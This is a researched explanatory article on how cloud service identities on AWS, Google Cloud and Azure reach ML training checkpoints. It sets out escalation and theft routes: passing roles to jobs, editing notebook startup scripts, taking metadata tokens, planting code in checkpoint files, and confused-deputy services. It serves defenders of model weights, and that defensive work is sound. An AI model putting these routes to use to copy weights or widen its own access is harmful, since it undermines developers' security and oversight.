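# Service identities on machine-learning platforms and their read access to training checkpoints

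## What are service identities, and why do they read training checkpoints?

A service identity is an account that belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Cloud providers use these accounts to decide which files and machines a program may use. Companies that develop machine-learning models run their notebooks, training jobs, evaluation programs and deployment pipelines under service identities, and many of these programs read checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who gains control of a service identity that can read checkpoints can therefore copy the model.

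### Buckets, identities and policies

Checkpoints on a cloud platform are usually in object storage, which keeps each file in a named container called a bucket. (Microsoft's Azure calls the bucket a container and places it inside a storage account.) Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls a service identity a role, Google Cloud calls it a service account, and Azure calls it a managed identity.

AWS allows one role per virtual machine at a time, and all programs on the machine share it. On Azure, a single managed identity can serve many machines. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes two kinds of account that customers do not set up. Default service accounts appear automatically when a customer turns on certain products, and the customer is then responsible for them. Service agents are accounts that Google creates and manages so that its own products can act in a customer's project.

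A new identity can do nothing until someone writes a permission policy for it. The policy specifies the scope of the permission, which consists of actions, such as reading, writing or listing files, and the buckets or files they apply to. An asterisk in place of a bucket's name extends the scope to every bucket in the account.

Most of these permissions are standing access, meaning they remain in force even when no task needs them. An evaluation program that runs for twenty minutes a day can usually read its bucket all day.

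### How a job reads a file without a login

To use its permissions, a program needs an access token, a short-lived string that proves its service identity to the cloud. It gets the token from the metadata service, which programs on a cloud machine can reach at a local address. On Google Cloud, the steps are as follows.

1. An administrator creates a service account, gives it permission to read the bucket, and attaches it to a machine. This happens once, before training.
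2. The training job starts on that machine, and its storage library sends a request to the metadata service.
3. The metadata service returns an access token. In Google's example the token lasts 3,599 seconds, one second short of an hour.
4. The job sends the storage service a request for the checkpoint, with the token attached.
5. The storage service checks the token and the policy, and sends the file.

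The library fetches a new token before the old one expires, so the job can keep reading for weeks. AWS and Azure work similarly. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that AWS's software libraries automatically fetch the credentials, a temporary key pair with a token. Microsoft's *How managed identities for Azure resources work with Azure virtual machines* explains that Azure's token comes from Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity directory.

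Before this design, programmers often stored permanent passwords or keys in code and configuration files. Microsoft's *What are managed identities for Azure resources?* presents removing that chore as the main benefit. The token's short life limits how long a stolen token works, but the permission behind it remains after the token expires, and anyone who can run code on the machine can request another. The storage service also receives no information in the five steps about which person wanted the file, or why.

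### One model from first training step to deployment

Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters, gives an idea of how much traffic a single model generates. The South Korean company Upstage trained it in late 2025 on 60 machines with eight GPUs each. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes the logs of that cluster, which ran on Lablup's scheduling software. The checkpoints were stored on a shared file server instead of in a bucket, so the permission system was different, but they still had to be read and written.

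Work on a model usually begins in a notebook, an interactive page where a researcher writes code and runs it on a cloud machine. Researchers use notebooks to try out small models, and later to open and study checkpoints of the large one. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, part of the manual for Amazon's machine-learning platform, covers notebooks that pass their own role to the training jobs they start, so the notebook and its jobs share one identity.

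An orchestrator then assigns machines to the training job, starts it, and restarts it after a failure. The job itself writes the checkpoints. Lablup counted 523 saves in 55 days, about one every 2.2 hours during the main phase, at roughly 1.3 terabytes each. Checkpoints are larger than the model because they also hold the optimizer state, the running averages needed to continue training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 840 gigabytes, made up of 280 gigabytes of weights and two more sets of numbers of the same size.

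Jobs read checkpoints back when they restart. Across 20 restarts of the Solar Open run, loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average. According to AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI*, SageMaker copies new checkpoints from the machine to a bucket during training and copies existing ones back when a job begins. The job therefore needs both read and write access to that bucket. Some systems write to the bucket less often. The one described in AWS's *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) keeps frequent checkpoints in the memory of the training machines and sends only periodic ones to storage.

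While the job runs, an experiment tracker records its settings and its error rate at each step. Solar Open's engineers used the commercial tracker Weights & Biases. These records are much smaller than a checkpoint, and a tracker doesn't need the weights to collect them, though many trackers can also store model files. The permissions for these tasks are often granted together. For example, AWS has a ready-made policy for job identities that covers stored data, experiment tracking with the open-source tool MLflow, and the publication of finished models.

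Evaluation harnesses also read checkpoints. A harness is a program that loads a checkpoint, runs it on a set of tests and records the scores, often on other machines while training continues. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes a Polish-led European language model whose checkpoints were taken at set intervals and tested on a separate cluster. Even the project behind *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a small Tamil language model, had checkpoints in several places before training ended. A program copied the newest checkpoint off the rented training machine about every two hours, a second process archived some of the copies on a local disk, and the team ran its evaluations on its own desktop-sized machines.

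The best figures on who reads checkpoints come from *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which reports how often jobs on ByteDance's platform had to rearrange a checkpoint to fit a different layout of GPUs. In six months this happened 1,870 times to resume pre-training and nearly 33,000 times for other purposes: 13,080 to move a model to another stage of training and 19,844 for evaluation. The count understates how often training jobs read their own checkpoints, because a restart on an unchanged layout needs no rearranging.

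Deployment starts with choosing the best checkpoint, which is often not the newest. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, describes the steps as listing the remaining checkpoints, comparing their error rates on validation data, loading the best one, and exporting it as a single file. A deployment pipeline then places the exported file on the machines that answer users' requests, and those machines load it each time they start.

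| Component | Reads | Writes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Data, and any checkpoint a researcher opens | Code, trial models, fine-tuned versions | Irregularly, when a researcher runs it |
| Orchestrator | Job settings; it can leave the checkpoints to the job | Job records | At every start and restart |
| Training job | Training data; the last checkpoint after a restart | Checkpoints and metrics | Writes about every 2.2 hours in Lablup's data; reads once per start |
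| Experiment tracker | Metrics and settings; model files if the team stores them there | Run records, charts, sometimes copies of checkpoints | Throughout the run for metrics; at each upload for model files |
| Evaluation harness | The full weights of each checkpoint under test | Scores, sometimes a converted copy of the weights | At set intervals during training, and on demand |
| Deployment pipeline | The list of candidates, then the chosen checkpoint | The exported model | At each release; serving machines read the export at each start |

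### Why read access is enough

Read access is enough to steal a model's weights, whereas the worst attacks on many computer systems require the ability to change or destroy something. A copy of the weights works as well as the original, and the original stays where it was, so no file is missing and no job fails. Backups and protection against deletion don't prevent this kind of theft. Afterwards, the company can't change the stolen weights as it could a leaked password, and withdrawing the identity's permission only prevents further copying.

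In a report on securing model weights, the American research organization RAND (2024) notes that a thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and a figure of less than half a cent for processing a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. A checkpoint that includes its optimizer state also allows training to continue from that point.

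RAND expects the weights of frontier models to be terabytes in size, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or block. But transfers of this size happen every day on a training platform. A monitor that measures only volume would have trouble distinguishing a theft from a restart or an evaluation, so it would also need to check where the data went.

### Why permanent, broad access is the easy default

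Training jobs restart at times when nobody is there to grant permissions, which makes it hard for a developer to approve each read separately and withdraw the permission when the job ends. Lablup, citing Meta, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. On the Solar Open cluster, the orchestrator retried automatically after a median of 11 minutes, including at night and on weekends. Having to wait for a person's approval would remove most of the benefit of automatic retries.

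Checkpoint locations also change. Each new run or continuation writes to a new path, converted copies appear next to the originals, and when a deployment pipeline picks the checkpoint with the lowest error rate, that file can't be named in advance. A policy that covers the whole bucket avoids the edits that a list of exact files would need each time.

Engineers also have good reason to grant broad access after dealing with a policy that stopped a training job. AWS has a support page for jobs that stop because a policy denies access to storage, even with Amazon's own general-purpose policy in place. That policy, which AWS calls "fairly broad", allows files to be read only if the bucket or file name contains certain words, such as "sagemaker". On a cluster like Solar Open's, a denied read at restart would leave 480 GPUs idle until someone found the fault. Lablup describes a similar failure,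 in which automatic restarts failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licenses after a hardware replacement.

Documentation and product design often favor broad access. AWS's documentation for training jobs first gives a sample policy that allows reading, writing and listing in every bucket, then a version limited to named buckets. Amazon's platform can also fetch data with temporary permissions based on who started the job. AWS's *Connect Studio JupyterLab notebooks to Amazon S3 Access Grants* explains that if this fails, the job falls back on its standing role, unless an administrator has removed the role's storage permissions.

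Such defaults can last for years, as they have on Google Cloud, where a new virtual machine could long read every bucket in its project by default. Datadog Security Labs' *Exploring Google Cloud Default Service Accounts* (2024) examined thousands of customers' machines in September and October 2024. Twenty percent still had this default access, and another 13 percent had the same account with no limits, which in effect made them administrators of the project. Google had by then stopped automatically granting the account its broad role in organizations created after May 3, 2024, but the change did not apply to older ones. The sample covers cloud machines of every kind, so it is better evidence of how rarely people revisit defaults than of what AI developers in particular do.

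### The RAND security levels

A developer should decide how much of this convenience to give up based on whom it wants to keep out. RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system can probably stop, and later work on the security of weights builds on this scale. SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL2 against most professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 covers most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the experts it interviewed agreed far more about the lower levels than about SL4 and SL5.

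RAND presents the levels as benchmarks rather than as a standard. It considers them for training, research environments and internal deployment, and warns that thieves can still take the weights from an otherwise well-defended company if a less secure copy exists. If a developer holds its training cluster to SL3 but lets an evaluation harness copy every checkpoint to a machine at SL1, the weights have only SL1 protection.

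## How does one service identity open many routes to the weights?

A bucket's policy may list six people and five service identities as readers of the checkpoints, while hundreds of people can obtain the files through those identities. A person can do this in four ways: start a job under the identity, change code or a model file that will run under it, take its access token from a running machine, or use a program that holds the token to fetch the files. A permission that allows any of these is an act-as permission. Training platforms need these permissions because researchers have to start their own jobs.

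### Starting a job under the identity

On AWS, a person who starts a training job names the role that the job will use. They need permission to create the job and, according to AWS's *roleArn* manual page, iam:PassRole, which lets them pass that role to an Amazon service. The role also needs a trust policy that lets the service use it. But AWS gives the same trust policy for all SageMaker execution roles, so the policy doesn't stop a person who may start one kind of job from using a role meant for another kind.

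AWS illustrates the risk with a user named Alice, who has no storage permissions. If Alice can pass the service a role that can read files, the service can read them on her behalf when it runs her job. On a training platform, Alice also writes the job's code, so she can have it copy a checkpoint to a place she can access. AWS lists 17 SageMaker operations in which the caller passes a role, including those that create notebooks, data-processing jobs and deployable models. Blocking a person from training jobs therefore achieves little if they can still pass the same role to a processing job.

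Administrators can limit iam:PassRole to named roles and named services. In most cases, AWS advises against using an asterisk in place of the role's name, because it could let whoever has the permission pass any role.

On Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, the aiplatform.customJobs.create permission lets its holder start a training job. According to Google Cloud, the job runs by default under a service agent called the Custom Code Service Agent. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* describes the permission as "highly privileged", because training jobs effectively give its holder editor-level access to other services in the project, including storage. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used this permission alone to reach every bucket in a project. Google has since fixed the flaws they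 reported, but the warning remains in its documentation.

A customer can also run jobs under its own service account. For most Google services, a user needs the permission iam.serviceAccounts.actAs on an account to attach it to a job. Google's managed version of Airflow, a program for scheduling jobs, once skipped this check, so users could attach any service account in the project. Google Cloud now requires the check, but organizations whose users deploy Airflow without the permission keep the old behavior until an administrator turns it off.

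### Changing code or a model file that the identity will run

A person who can't pass a role can sometimes still use one by changing the code on a machine that already has it. Grzelak explains in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* that AWS checks iam:PassRole only when someone assigns the role, so later changes to the code don't trigger the check. Anyone who can edit a notebook machine's startup script can therefore run code under the notebook's role, even if an administrator assigned that role months earlier.

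Grzelak recommends treating permission to change startup code as permission to run any code under the role. He sees the gap more as a side effect of how the platform works than as a vulnerability, which suggests that customers will have to close it in their own policies rather than wait for a patch.

Permission to write files can have the same effect. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report*, last updated in May 2026, covers machines that load their startup scripts from a bucket and production systems that load checkpoints from one. Some checkpoint formats can hold code that runs when a program opens the file. If someone replaces a checkpoint with such a file, the code runs under the identity of the program that loads it.

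An evaluation harness opens files that many people have produced. If it can read every project, a researcher who can write only to one project's folder could put a malicious checkpoint there and gain read access to all of them. An audit that covered only people with read permission would miss this researcher.

### Taking the access token from a running machine

A person who logs in to a cloud machine, or opens a terminal in a notebook, can request the machine's access token just as its programs do, even if the cloud's policy grants that person no permissions. To find everyone who can get a token this way, a company has to check who can log in to its machines as well as who appears in its policies.

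Google Cloud also has a permission that lets its holder create access tokens for a service account without logging in to a machine. Another permission lets its holder sign links that open a file to anyone who has the link. Google's threat model lists both as ways to take over a service account's access to storage. With a token or a link, a person can download the checkpoint from a different machine, and the training job's logs will not record the download.

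### Asking a program to fetch the file

A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its broad rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. That person only has to send a request, without holding the program's token or running code under its identity. For example, an evaluation service might accept the path of a checkpoint, load the file, and save a converted copy to a folder the user chooses. If the service never checks whether the user may read that checkpoint, any user can obtain any checkpoint the service can read.

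Google gives two examples from its own products. A person who can create or modify jobs in its Storage Transfer Service can have the service copy a sensitive bucket to a bucket in another project. Google warns that monitoring aimed at direct file reads may miss such a copy. In the other example, a data pipeline starts whenever a new file arrives in a bucket. A person who can write to that bucket can craft a file that makes the pipeline read data from a different project and write it to a location that person chooses. In both cases the storage service allows the request because it is valid and comes from an authorized identity.

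### Counting routes and readers

Two counts measure how far access extends. Let D be the set of people who have direct read access to the checkpoints, including anyone who can edit the bucket's policy, since they can grant themselves read access. For each service identity s that can read the checkpoints, let A(s) be the set of people who can act through s in any of the four ways. Vertical bars stand for the number of people in a set, Σ for a sum over all the identities, and ∪ for merging sets so that each person appears once.

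Routes = |D| + Σ|A(s)|

Effective readers = |D ∪ all A(s)|

A person who can act through three identities adds three routes but only one effective reader. Each route is a permission that a company would have to withdraw or watch. Effective readers are the people who could copy the weights, or whose accounts a thief could use to do so.

Service identities can also act through one another, which makes A(s) larger than it first appears. In the 2019 Capital One breach, the attacker used a virtual machine's role to take on a second role that could read the bank's storage. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, use this breach as their main example of how permissions spread from one identity to another on AWS. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 templates for such transfers, 42 of them for running code under another identity.

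Hu and Khurshid's program first gives each person and identity its directly assigned permissions. It then passes permissions along every existing link, such as from a role to the machine that uses it, until another round adds nothing. Next, it checks whether the permissions an attacker now holds would allow new links, and continues from there. The same approach works for A(s). If the notebook's role can pass the orchestrator's role, everyone who can act through the notebook also belongs in A(orchestrator), and the company has to repeat the check until no set grows. Hu and Khurshid found at least one path of five or more steps in each of two real company configurations they tested.

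Cloud providers offer tools that do part of this work. AWS (2025) introduced an analysis that lists all users and roles in an organization with access to a chosen bucket, and repeats it daily. The analysis accounts for several layers of policy, including permissions boundaries, which cap what an identity can do (AWS, *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*). It gives the company a good list of D and of the identities to examine, but the company still has to find out who can act through each role.

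Google's Policy Analyzer can also search for people who can impersonate the service accounts it finds. Google Cloud lists six permissions that this search covers, but aiplatform.customJobs.create, the permission to start a training job, isn't one of them. The search can therefore miss people who reach the checkpoints by starting a training job, a route that Google warns about. The tool also ignores deny policies, so it may list people whose access an administrator has blocked. The impersonation search is off by default, and Google Cloud describes it as "very expensive" because it runs many additional queries.

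Independent tools have gaps as well. Hu and Khurshid divided the ways of gaining permissions on AWS into five categories and examined four existing detectors, none of which fully covered even one category. The monitoring company Datadog has a growing public catalog of permission sets that let someone gain further rights on AWS. Art and Maher (2026) reported 65 of these sets in *Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups*. A company that relies on one of these tools should treat the tool's count as a minimum.

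Companies also lose track of the identities themselves. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), service identities outnumber people many times over, and companies create them outside the procedures that govern accounts when employees join, change jobs or leave. An account from a finished project can keep its read access for years without anyone reviewing it. Each such account that can read checkpoints adds another A(s) term to the sum.

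### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has 40 model projects and six administrators who can read every checkpoint directly. Five service identities can also read every checkpoint. There are 120 people who can act through the notebook role, 150 through the orchestrator, 200 through the experiment tracker, 60 through the evaluation harness, and 25 through the deployment pipeline. For simplicity, none of the administrators is among these users.

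There are 6 + 120 + 150 + 200 + 60 + 25 = 561 routes. Many people use several of the systems, so counting each person once gives 210 effective readers, the six administrators and 204 others. The 204 have 2.7 routes each on average, so removing someone's notebook access will often leave them with another way to the same files.

All 210 people can read the checkpoints of all 40 projects, so there are 210 × 40 = 8,400 pairs of a person and a project whose weights that person can copy. This count is useful because a company can reduce it greatly without taking away anyone's tools.

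Suppose that the company now splits every identity by project, so that each project has its own notebook role, its own harness role and so on. The 204 people who aren't administrators work on two projects each, and can act only through the identities of those two. The number of pairs falls by 92 percent:

204 × 2 + 6 × 40 = 408 + 240 = 648

Now suppose that the company splits everything except the evaluation harness, perhaps because the team that runs it wants to compare models across projects. The 60 people who can act through the harness can still read all 40 projects, and the other 144 are limited to two:

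60 × 40 + 144 × 2 + 6 × 40 = 2,400 + 288 + 240 = 2,928

One exception has made the total four and a half times as large, even though the harness has the second-smallest group of users. Each user of the harness can read 38 projects besides their own two, so an exception for an identity with n users adds 38 × n pairs to the 648. The table shows this calculation for each identity separately.

| Identity that keeps access to all 40 projects | People who can act through it | Person-project pairs |
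|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 648 |
| Deployment pipeline | 25 | 1,598 |
| Evaluation harness | 60 | 2,928 |
| Notebook | 120 | 5,208 |
| Orchestrator | 150 | 6,348 |
| Experiment tracker | 200 | 8,248 |

If the tracker is the exception, the company has split four identities into 160 but reduced the number of pairs by less than 2 percent. The result depends mostly on the broadest remaining identity, where breadth is the number of people behind an identity multiplied by the number of projects it can read. A company with limited time should therefore start with the broadest identity, even if another is easier to change.

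The figure of 648 also depends on who can use the new identities. If the company creates 40 harness roles but still lets all 60 users pass any of them, each user can choose another project's role, and the total remains 2,928. Narrowing what an identity can read (methods are covered under "How narrowly can a service identity be scoped?") only helps if the company also narrows the act-as permissions.

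### Limits of the count

The formulas count every route equally, but some are much easier to use than others, so two companies with 561 routes each could face quite different risks. A researcher who starts training jobs every day needs no special skill to start one that copies a checkpoint. Hiding code in a model file takes more knowledge, and the attempt fails if the harness accepts only file formats that can't contain code.

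The 561 routes also share common causes, so they are not independent chances of theft. Suppose attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of taking over each employee's account, independently of the others. The chance that they get at least one account with access to the weights in a year is 0.6 percent for the six administrators and 19 percent for all 210 effective readers. The same calculation with 561 routes gives 43 percent, which is too high because it counts many of the accounts several times. But a single mistake can open many routes at once, because a change to a SageMaker role's permissions applies to everyone who works under that role. One careless edit to the notebook role would affect all 120 of its users.

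Some routes leave better records than others. AWS doesn't log the use of iam:PassRole itself, but the log entry for the new job or machine shows which role it received. To detect changed startup code, Grzelak suggests watching for someone stopping, updating and restarting a notebook, especially if they don't normally manage it. Google Cloud always logs administrative changes but doesn't log file reads by default, so a company that hasn't turned on those logs may be unable to tell which checkpoints a thief copied. Good logs may also deter an employee who expects to be identified.

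Finally, the count describes a single day, while permissions keep changing. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) followed service identities in a large Azure installation and found persistent patterns of growing privilege that a single snapshot doesn't reveal. An identity may gain access for a release, lose it, and gain it again for the next one. In that case, a count made between releases would be lower than one made during a release, so a company should repeat the count and focus on the highest result.

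## What can a research notebook read by default?

On AWS and Google Cloud, a notebook normally runs its user's code under the workspace's service identity, so the code can read whatever that identity can read. Until 2025, the role created by AWS's quickest setup could read every bucket in the customer's account. AWS has since narrowed this role for new workspaces, but older roles keep their broad access until someone edits them. The standard policy for new roles still allows indirect access to checkpoints.

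### Who shares a notebook's role

Amazon's notebook environment, SageMaker Studio, groups users into a domain. Each person has a user profile and works in spaces, which hold notebooks and their files. According to AWS's *Understanding domain space permissions and execution roles*, a private space uses the role of its owner's profile, while everyone in a shared space uses that space's role.

Administrators can therefore give each person a different role, but by default users share one. A profile created without its own role gets the domain's role, as AWS's *Permissions management* explains. According to AWS's *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI*, the quick setup creates one role for the domain, the user profile and any shared spaces.

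Restricting private spaces also does little if the same people can enter a shared space that has a broader role. AWS gives the example of a team with full access to storage from a shared space and read-only access to the buckets from members' private spaces. Anyone on that team could copy a checkpoint from either kind of space.

### Who appears in the logs

Sharing a role also makes it harder to find out who copied a file. AWS's *Now track user identity for API calls from Amazon SageMaker Studio* (2022) says that administrators often set up one role for several data scientists with similar needs. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, then recorded the role but not the person using it. Notebook machines that share a role have the same problem, because AWS gives their sessions the same name in the log.

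AWS now has several settings that help identify which user took an action. One records the user's profile name with each action, and the name carries over to training jobs started from the notebook. But AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity*, which covers the older version of Studio, says this doesn't work in shared spaces, where investigators would need it most. Another setting includes the user's name in the role's session name when they use the Studio website. If this setting is off, AWS names every such session "SageMaker".

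AWS added a third option in August 2025. *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation* (2025) describes a feature that traces notebook actions to a person and lets administrators grant storage access by user. This could narrow what a notebook can read as well as improve the logs. However, administrators have to turn it on, and they also have to remove the shared role's storage permissions if they want each user's own permissions to set the limit.

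### Aqua Security's test of the default role

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) examined the roles that AWS creates or recommends when a customer first uses a service. The role from SageMaker's quick setup could list, read and write files in every bucket in the account. Aqua found similarly broad default roles in Glue, Amazon's service for preparing data, and in EMR, its service for processing large datasets.

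The researchers then tested whether an outsider could use the SageMaker role without logging in to AWS. They prepared a model with a file of loading code on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. When a user imported the model, SageMaker ran that code under the default role. Hugging Face's software library has a setting that blocks code from imported models, but it didn't block this file because SageMaker's own software ran it.

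The imported code searched the account for the buckets where Glue keeps its job scripts and altered the scripts in all of them. The next time a job ran, the altered script would send the credentials of Glue's role to the attacker. One imported model could therefore give an outsider control of two service identities.

A thief who only wanted the weights could have stopped after the first step, since the SageMaker role could already read the checkpoints. The second identity would matter if the company found and removed the malicious model, because the altered Glue jobs would still be there.

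Aqua also describes how a person who can edit Glue jobs might become an administrator. The person could use Glue's default role to change the templates that a company uses to set up its cloud resources, and a changed template could create a role with full rights. This works only if whoever later deploys the template has permission to create such roles. As an administrator, the person could then open any checkpoint bucket whose policy had blocked the notebook. Aqua considers the scenario more realistic for an insider than for an outsider.

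AWS responded by narrowing the default roles. Aqua Security reports that SageMaker's new role covers only the buckets created during setup, and that AWS made similar changes for Glue and EMR. AWS also emailed affected customers that they needed to restrict their existing roles. In its statement, AWS confirmed that the services were "operating as expected" and said the new policies had resolved the issue. These claims are compatible because the permission system had correctly enforced a policy that was too broad, and AWS treats the roles already in a customer's account as the customer's responsibility.

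SentinelOne, a second security company, obtained similar results with the same role. In its *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI*, a notebook downloaded files that belonged to another SageMaker domain and configuration files from a production bucket. The notebook also had internet access by default, so anyone who controlled it could have sent the files out of the company. SentinelOne adds that AWS's change applies only to new roles, and that older ones keep their permissions until someone edits them.

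Both companies sell products that look for such roles, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But AWS changed its policies in response, which supports the main finding. The tests show what the role could reach, but neither company reports an attacker using it against a real customer.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the fix. Its quick setup page still lists AmazonS3FullAccess, which covers every bucket, among the policies that a new role receives. That conflicts with the narrowing that Aqua reports and with SentinelOne's list of the role's policies, which omits AmazonS3FullAccess. Rather than rely on any of these descriptions, an administrator can check the policies on the role in their own account.

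### What the standard SageMaker policy allows

Roles that customers create for SageMaker through the AWS console automatically get AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, the general-purpose policy described earlier. Four of its permissions matter for checkpoints. The table is based on AWS's published policy text.

| Permission | What it covers | What it means for checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Read, write and delete files | Any bucket or file with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in its name | The notebook can copy a checkpoint with a matching name |
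| Read files | Any file with the tag "SageMaker" set to "true", in any bucket | A label on a checkpoint is enough to open it |
| List files | Every bucket | The notebook can find checkpoints that it can't open |
| Pass a role to SageMaker | Every role in the account | The notebook can start a job under a role with more access |

The first rule matches the word "sagemaker" anywhere in the bucket's name or the file's path. Every notebook under this policy can therefore read a bucket called "sagemaker-checkpoints", whichever project the notebook belongs to. In a bucket called "research-models", notebooks can read only files with the word in their path, such as those in a folder called "sagemaker".

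Many checkpoints will have a matching name that nobody chose. SageMaker's default bucket is named "sagemaker" followed by the region and the account number, and AWS's sample code for a training job saves the results there. If 40 projects in one account follow the sample, each project's notebook can read the other 39 projects' models.

A company can close part of this gap by encrypting a bucket with a key that it manages itself. The policy lets a notebook look up such keys but not decrypt files with them, so the notebook can't read the checkpoints unless someone also gives its role permission to use the key.

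However, better names and encryption don't protect against the fourth permission, because a notebook that can't open a checkpoint can start a training job under a role that can. Any role with AWS's June 2026 policy for job roles could serve this purpose, since the policy covers all buckets in the account and includes the right to decrypt (see "What access do training jobs and orchestrators carry?").

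In the worked example above, giving each of the 40 projects its own notebook role would do little to separate them if every role had this policy, because notebook users in one project could pass another project's role. To separate its projects, a company has to replace the policy's rule on passing roles as well as its rules on storage.

The policy also lets a notebook read passwords and keys stored in any secret whose name starts with "AmazonSageMaker-" or that has the SageMaker tag. In its test, SentinelOne used a notebook in one domain to read a key that belonged to another domain and the login details of a database. If a team keeps a storage key in such a secret, a notebook could use it to reach a bucket that its own role can't open.

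AWS is unlikely to reduce these permissions. It doesn't remove permissions from the policies it manages, because doing so could break customers' existing work. It does add permissions, which take effect immediately for every role that has the policy. A company that wants to grant less access has to write its own policy, as covered under "How narrowly can a service identity be scoped?".

Since June 2026, new workspaces have come with a second policy. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now sets up in seconds* (2026) announced that the quick setup automatically adds permissions to fine-tune, evaluate and deploy models. According to AWS, this policy, like AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, allows reading and writing in the account's buckets with "sagemaker" in their names. If an administrator removed AmazonSageMakerFullAccess from a new role but overlooked the second policy, checkpoints in those buckets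 would still be readable.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google's notebook service, Workbench, has two access modes, which control who can open a notebook but not what it can read. Google Cloud's *Manage access to a Agent Platform Workbench instance's JupyterLab interface* explains that in the first mode, only one named person can open the notebook. In the second, several people can open it if they have the iam.serviceAccounts.actAs permission on its service account. That permission also lets them run jobs under the account. In both modes, the code normally runs under the service account of the notebook's machine.

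The service account may be the default account for virtual machines, which in older organizations often still has the broad Editor role. Google Cloud strongly recommends turning off the automatic grant of that role and replacing it where the account already has it. Administrators have to do this carefully, since programs that depend on the account can stop working.

A second limit, the access scope, applies to each machine. A program can use a permission only if both the account's role and the machine's scope allow it. The default scope permits reading from storage but not writing to it, which protects files from damage but doesn't stop anyone from copying weights. Scopes have no effect on requests sent through gRPC, a protocol that some programs use to contact Google's services. Google Cloud calls scopes a legacy method and advises customers to set the widest one and limit the account's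 roles instead.

Google also lets a notebook use its owner's personal login instead of a service account. According to Google Cloud's *Create an instance with user credential access*, someone has to select this option when creating the notebook, and the owner then has to consent once. The notebook can then read whatever its owner can read, so two researchers on different projects no longer share access. But a malicious model running in the notebook gets the same access, which for a senior researcher or an administrator may be wider than that of a well-restricted service account. Organizations also can't use their logs to check how the notebook service uses these logins.

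Azure Machine Learning separates the workspace from the machine that runs a notebook. The workspace has a managed identity, which it uses to reach its own storage account. The notebook's machine can have a different managed identity, or the code can use the user's login. An administrator has to check all three to learn what a notebook can read. A workspace can also connect to storage with an account key, which gives anyone who obtains it access to the whole storage account (see "What happens when a storage token takes the place of an identity?").

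### How common broad access is

In Datadog Security Labs' survey of Google Cloud, about a third of virtual machines ran under the default account. Some of these machines may have been less exposed than others, because 31 percent of projects had not given the account a privileged role, or had removed it.

Some organizations host their notebooks on Kubernetes, a system for running many programs on a shared group of machines. Datadog also looked at Kubernetes clusters and found the default account in use on 46 percent of them. On 27 percent of all clusters the account had the default scope, and on another 7 percent it had no limits. Google offers a setting that stops programs on a cluster from using the machine's identity, but it was off on 28 percent of the clusters where customers have to turn it on themselves. On those clusters, a notebook could obtain the machine's access token even if nobody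 had given the notebook an identity.

These figures come from customers of Datadog, which sells a product that finds such settings. Those customers already pay for monitoring, so they may be more careful than the average organization. The share among notebooks alone could be higher or lower.

For AWS, the main unknown is how many of the old quick-setup roles remain. Aqua doesn't say how many customers AWS emailed, or how many of them then changed their roles. Until it checks, a company that set up SageMaker before the 2025 change should assume that its notebooks can still read every bucket.

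## What access do training jobs and orchestrators carry?

A training job needs to read and write the checkpoints of one model, and an orchestrator only needs to start the job. The two often share a service identity that can do both for every model in the company. Google Cloud's default identity for training jobs can read and write every bucket in its project. Ray, an open-source framework for running programs across many machines, creates a role on AWS that can read and write every bucket in the account.

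### What each one needs

A job that trains one model needs to write its own checkpoints and read them back. If it builds on an earlier model, it also needs to read its starting checkpoint. A policy could grant the job read access to that one file and read and write access to one folder, with no access to other projects.

By contrast, AWS's June 2026 policy for job roles covers every bucket in the account, so giving each project its own job role doesn't narrow access if all the roles have this policy.

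An orchestrator needs permission to create, check and stop jobs, and act-as permission on the identity each job will use. It passes the checkpoint's location to the job as text, and the job opens the file, so the orchestrator doesn't need permission to read weights.

If the orchestrator itself can read the checkpoint bucket, a thief with its access token can download the files without starting a job. Without that permission, a thief who controls the orchestrator has to start a job to copy a checkpoint, and the job leaves a record.

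### How the two identities merge

When an orchestrator and a training job share an AWS machine, their permissions merge automatically because the machine's single role needs the permissions of both.

Job launchers can have the same effect through their defaults. Prefect, a tool for scheduling data and machine-learning work, lets users set the service account that a Google training job runs under. According to its documentation, the program that submits the job needs act-as permission on that account. The setting overrides any service account in the submitting program's credentials, which implies that a job with no account set can inherit the orchestrator's. The documentation names Google's Custom Code Service Agent, the broad default described below, as another fallback.

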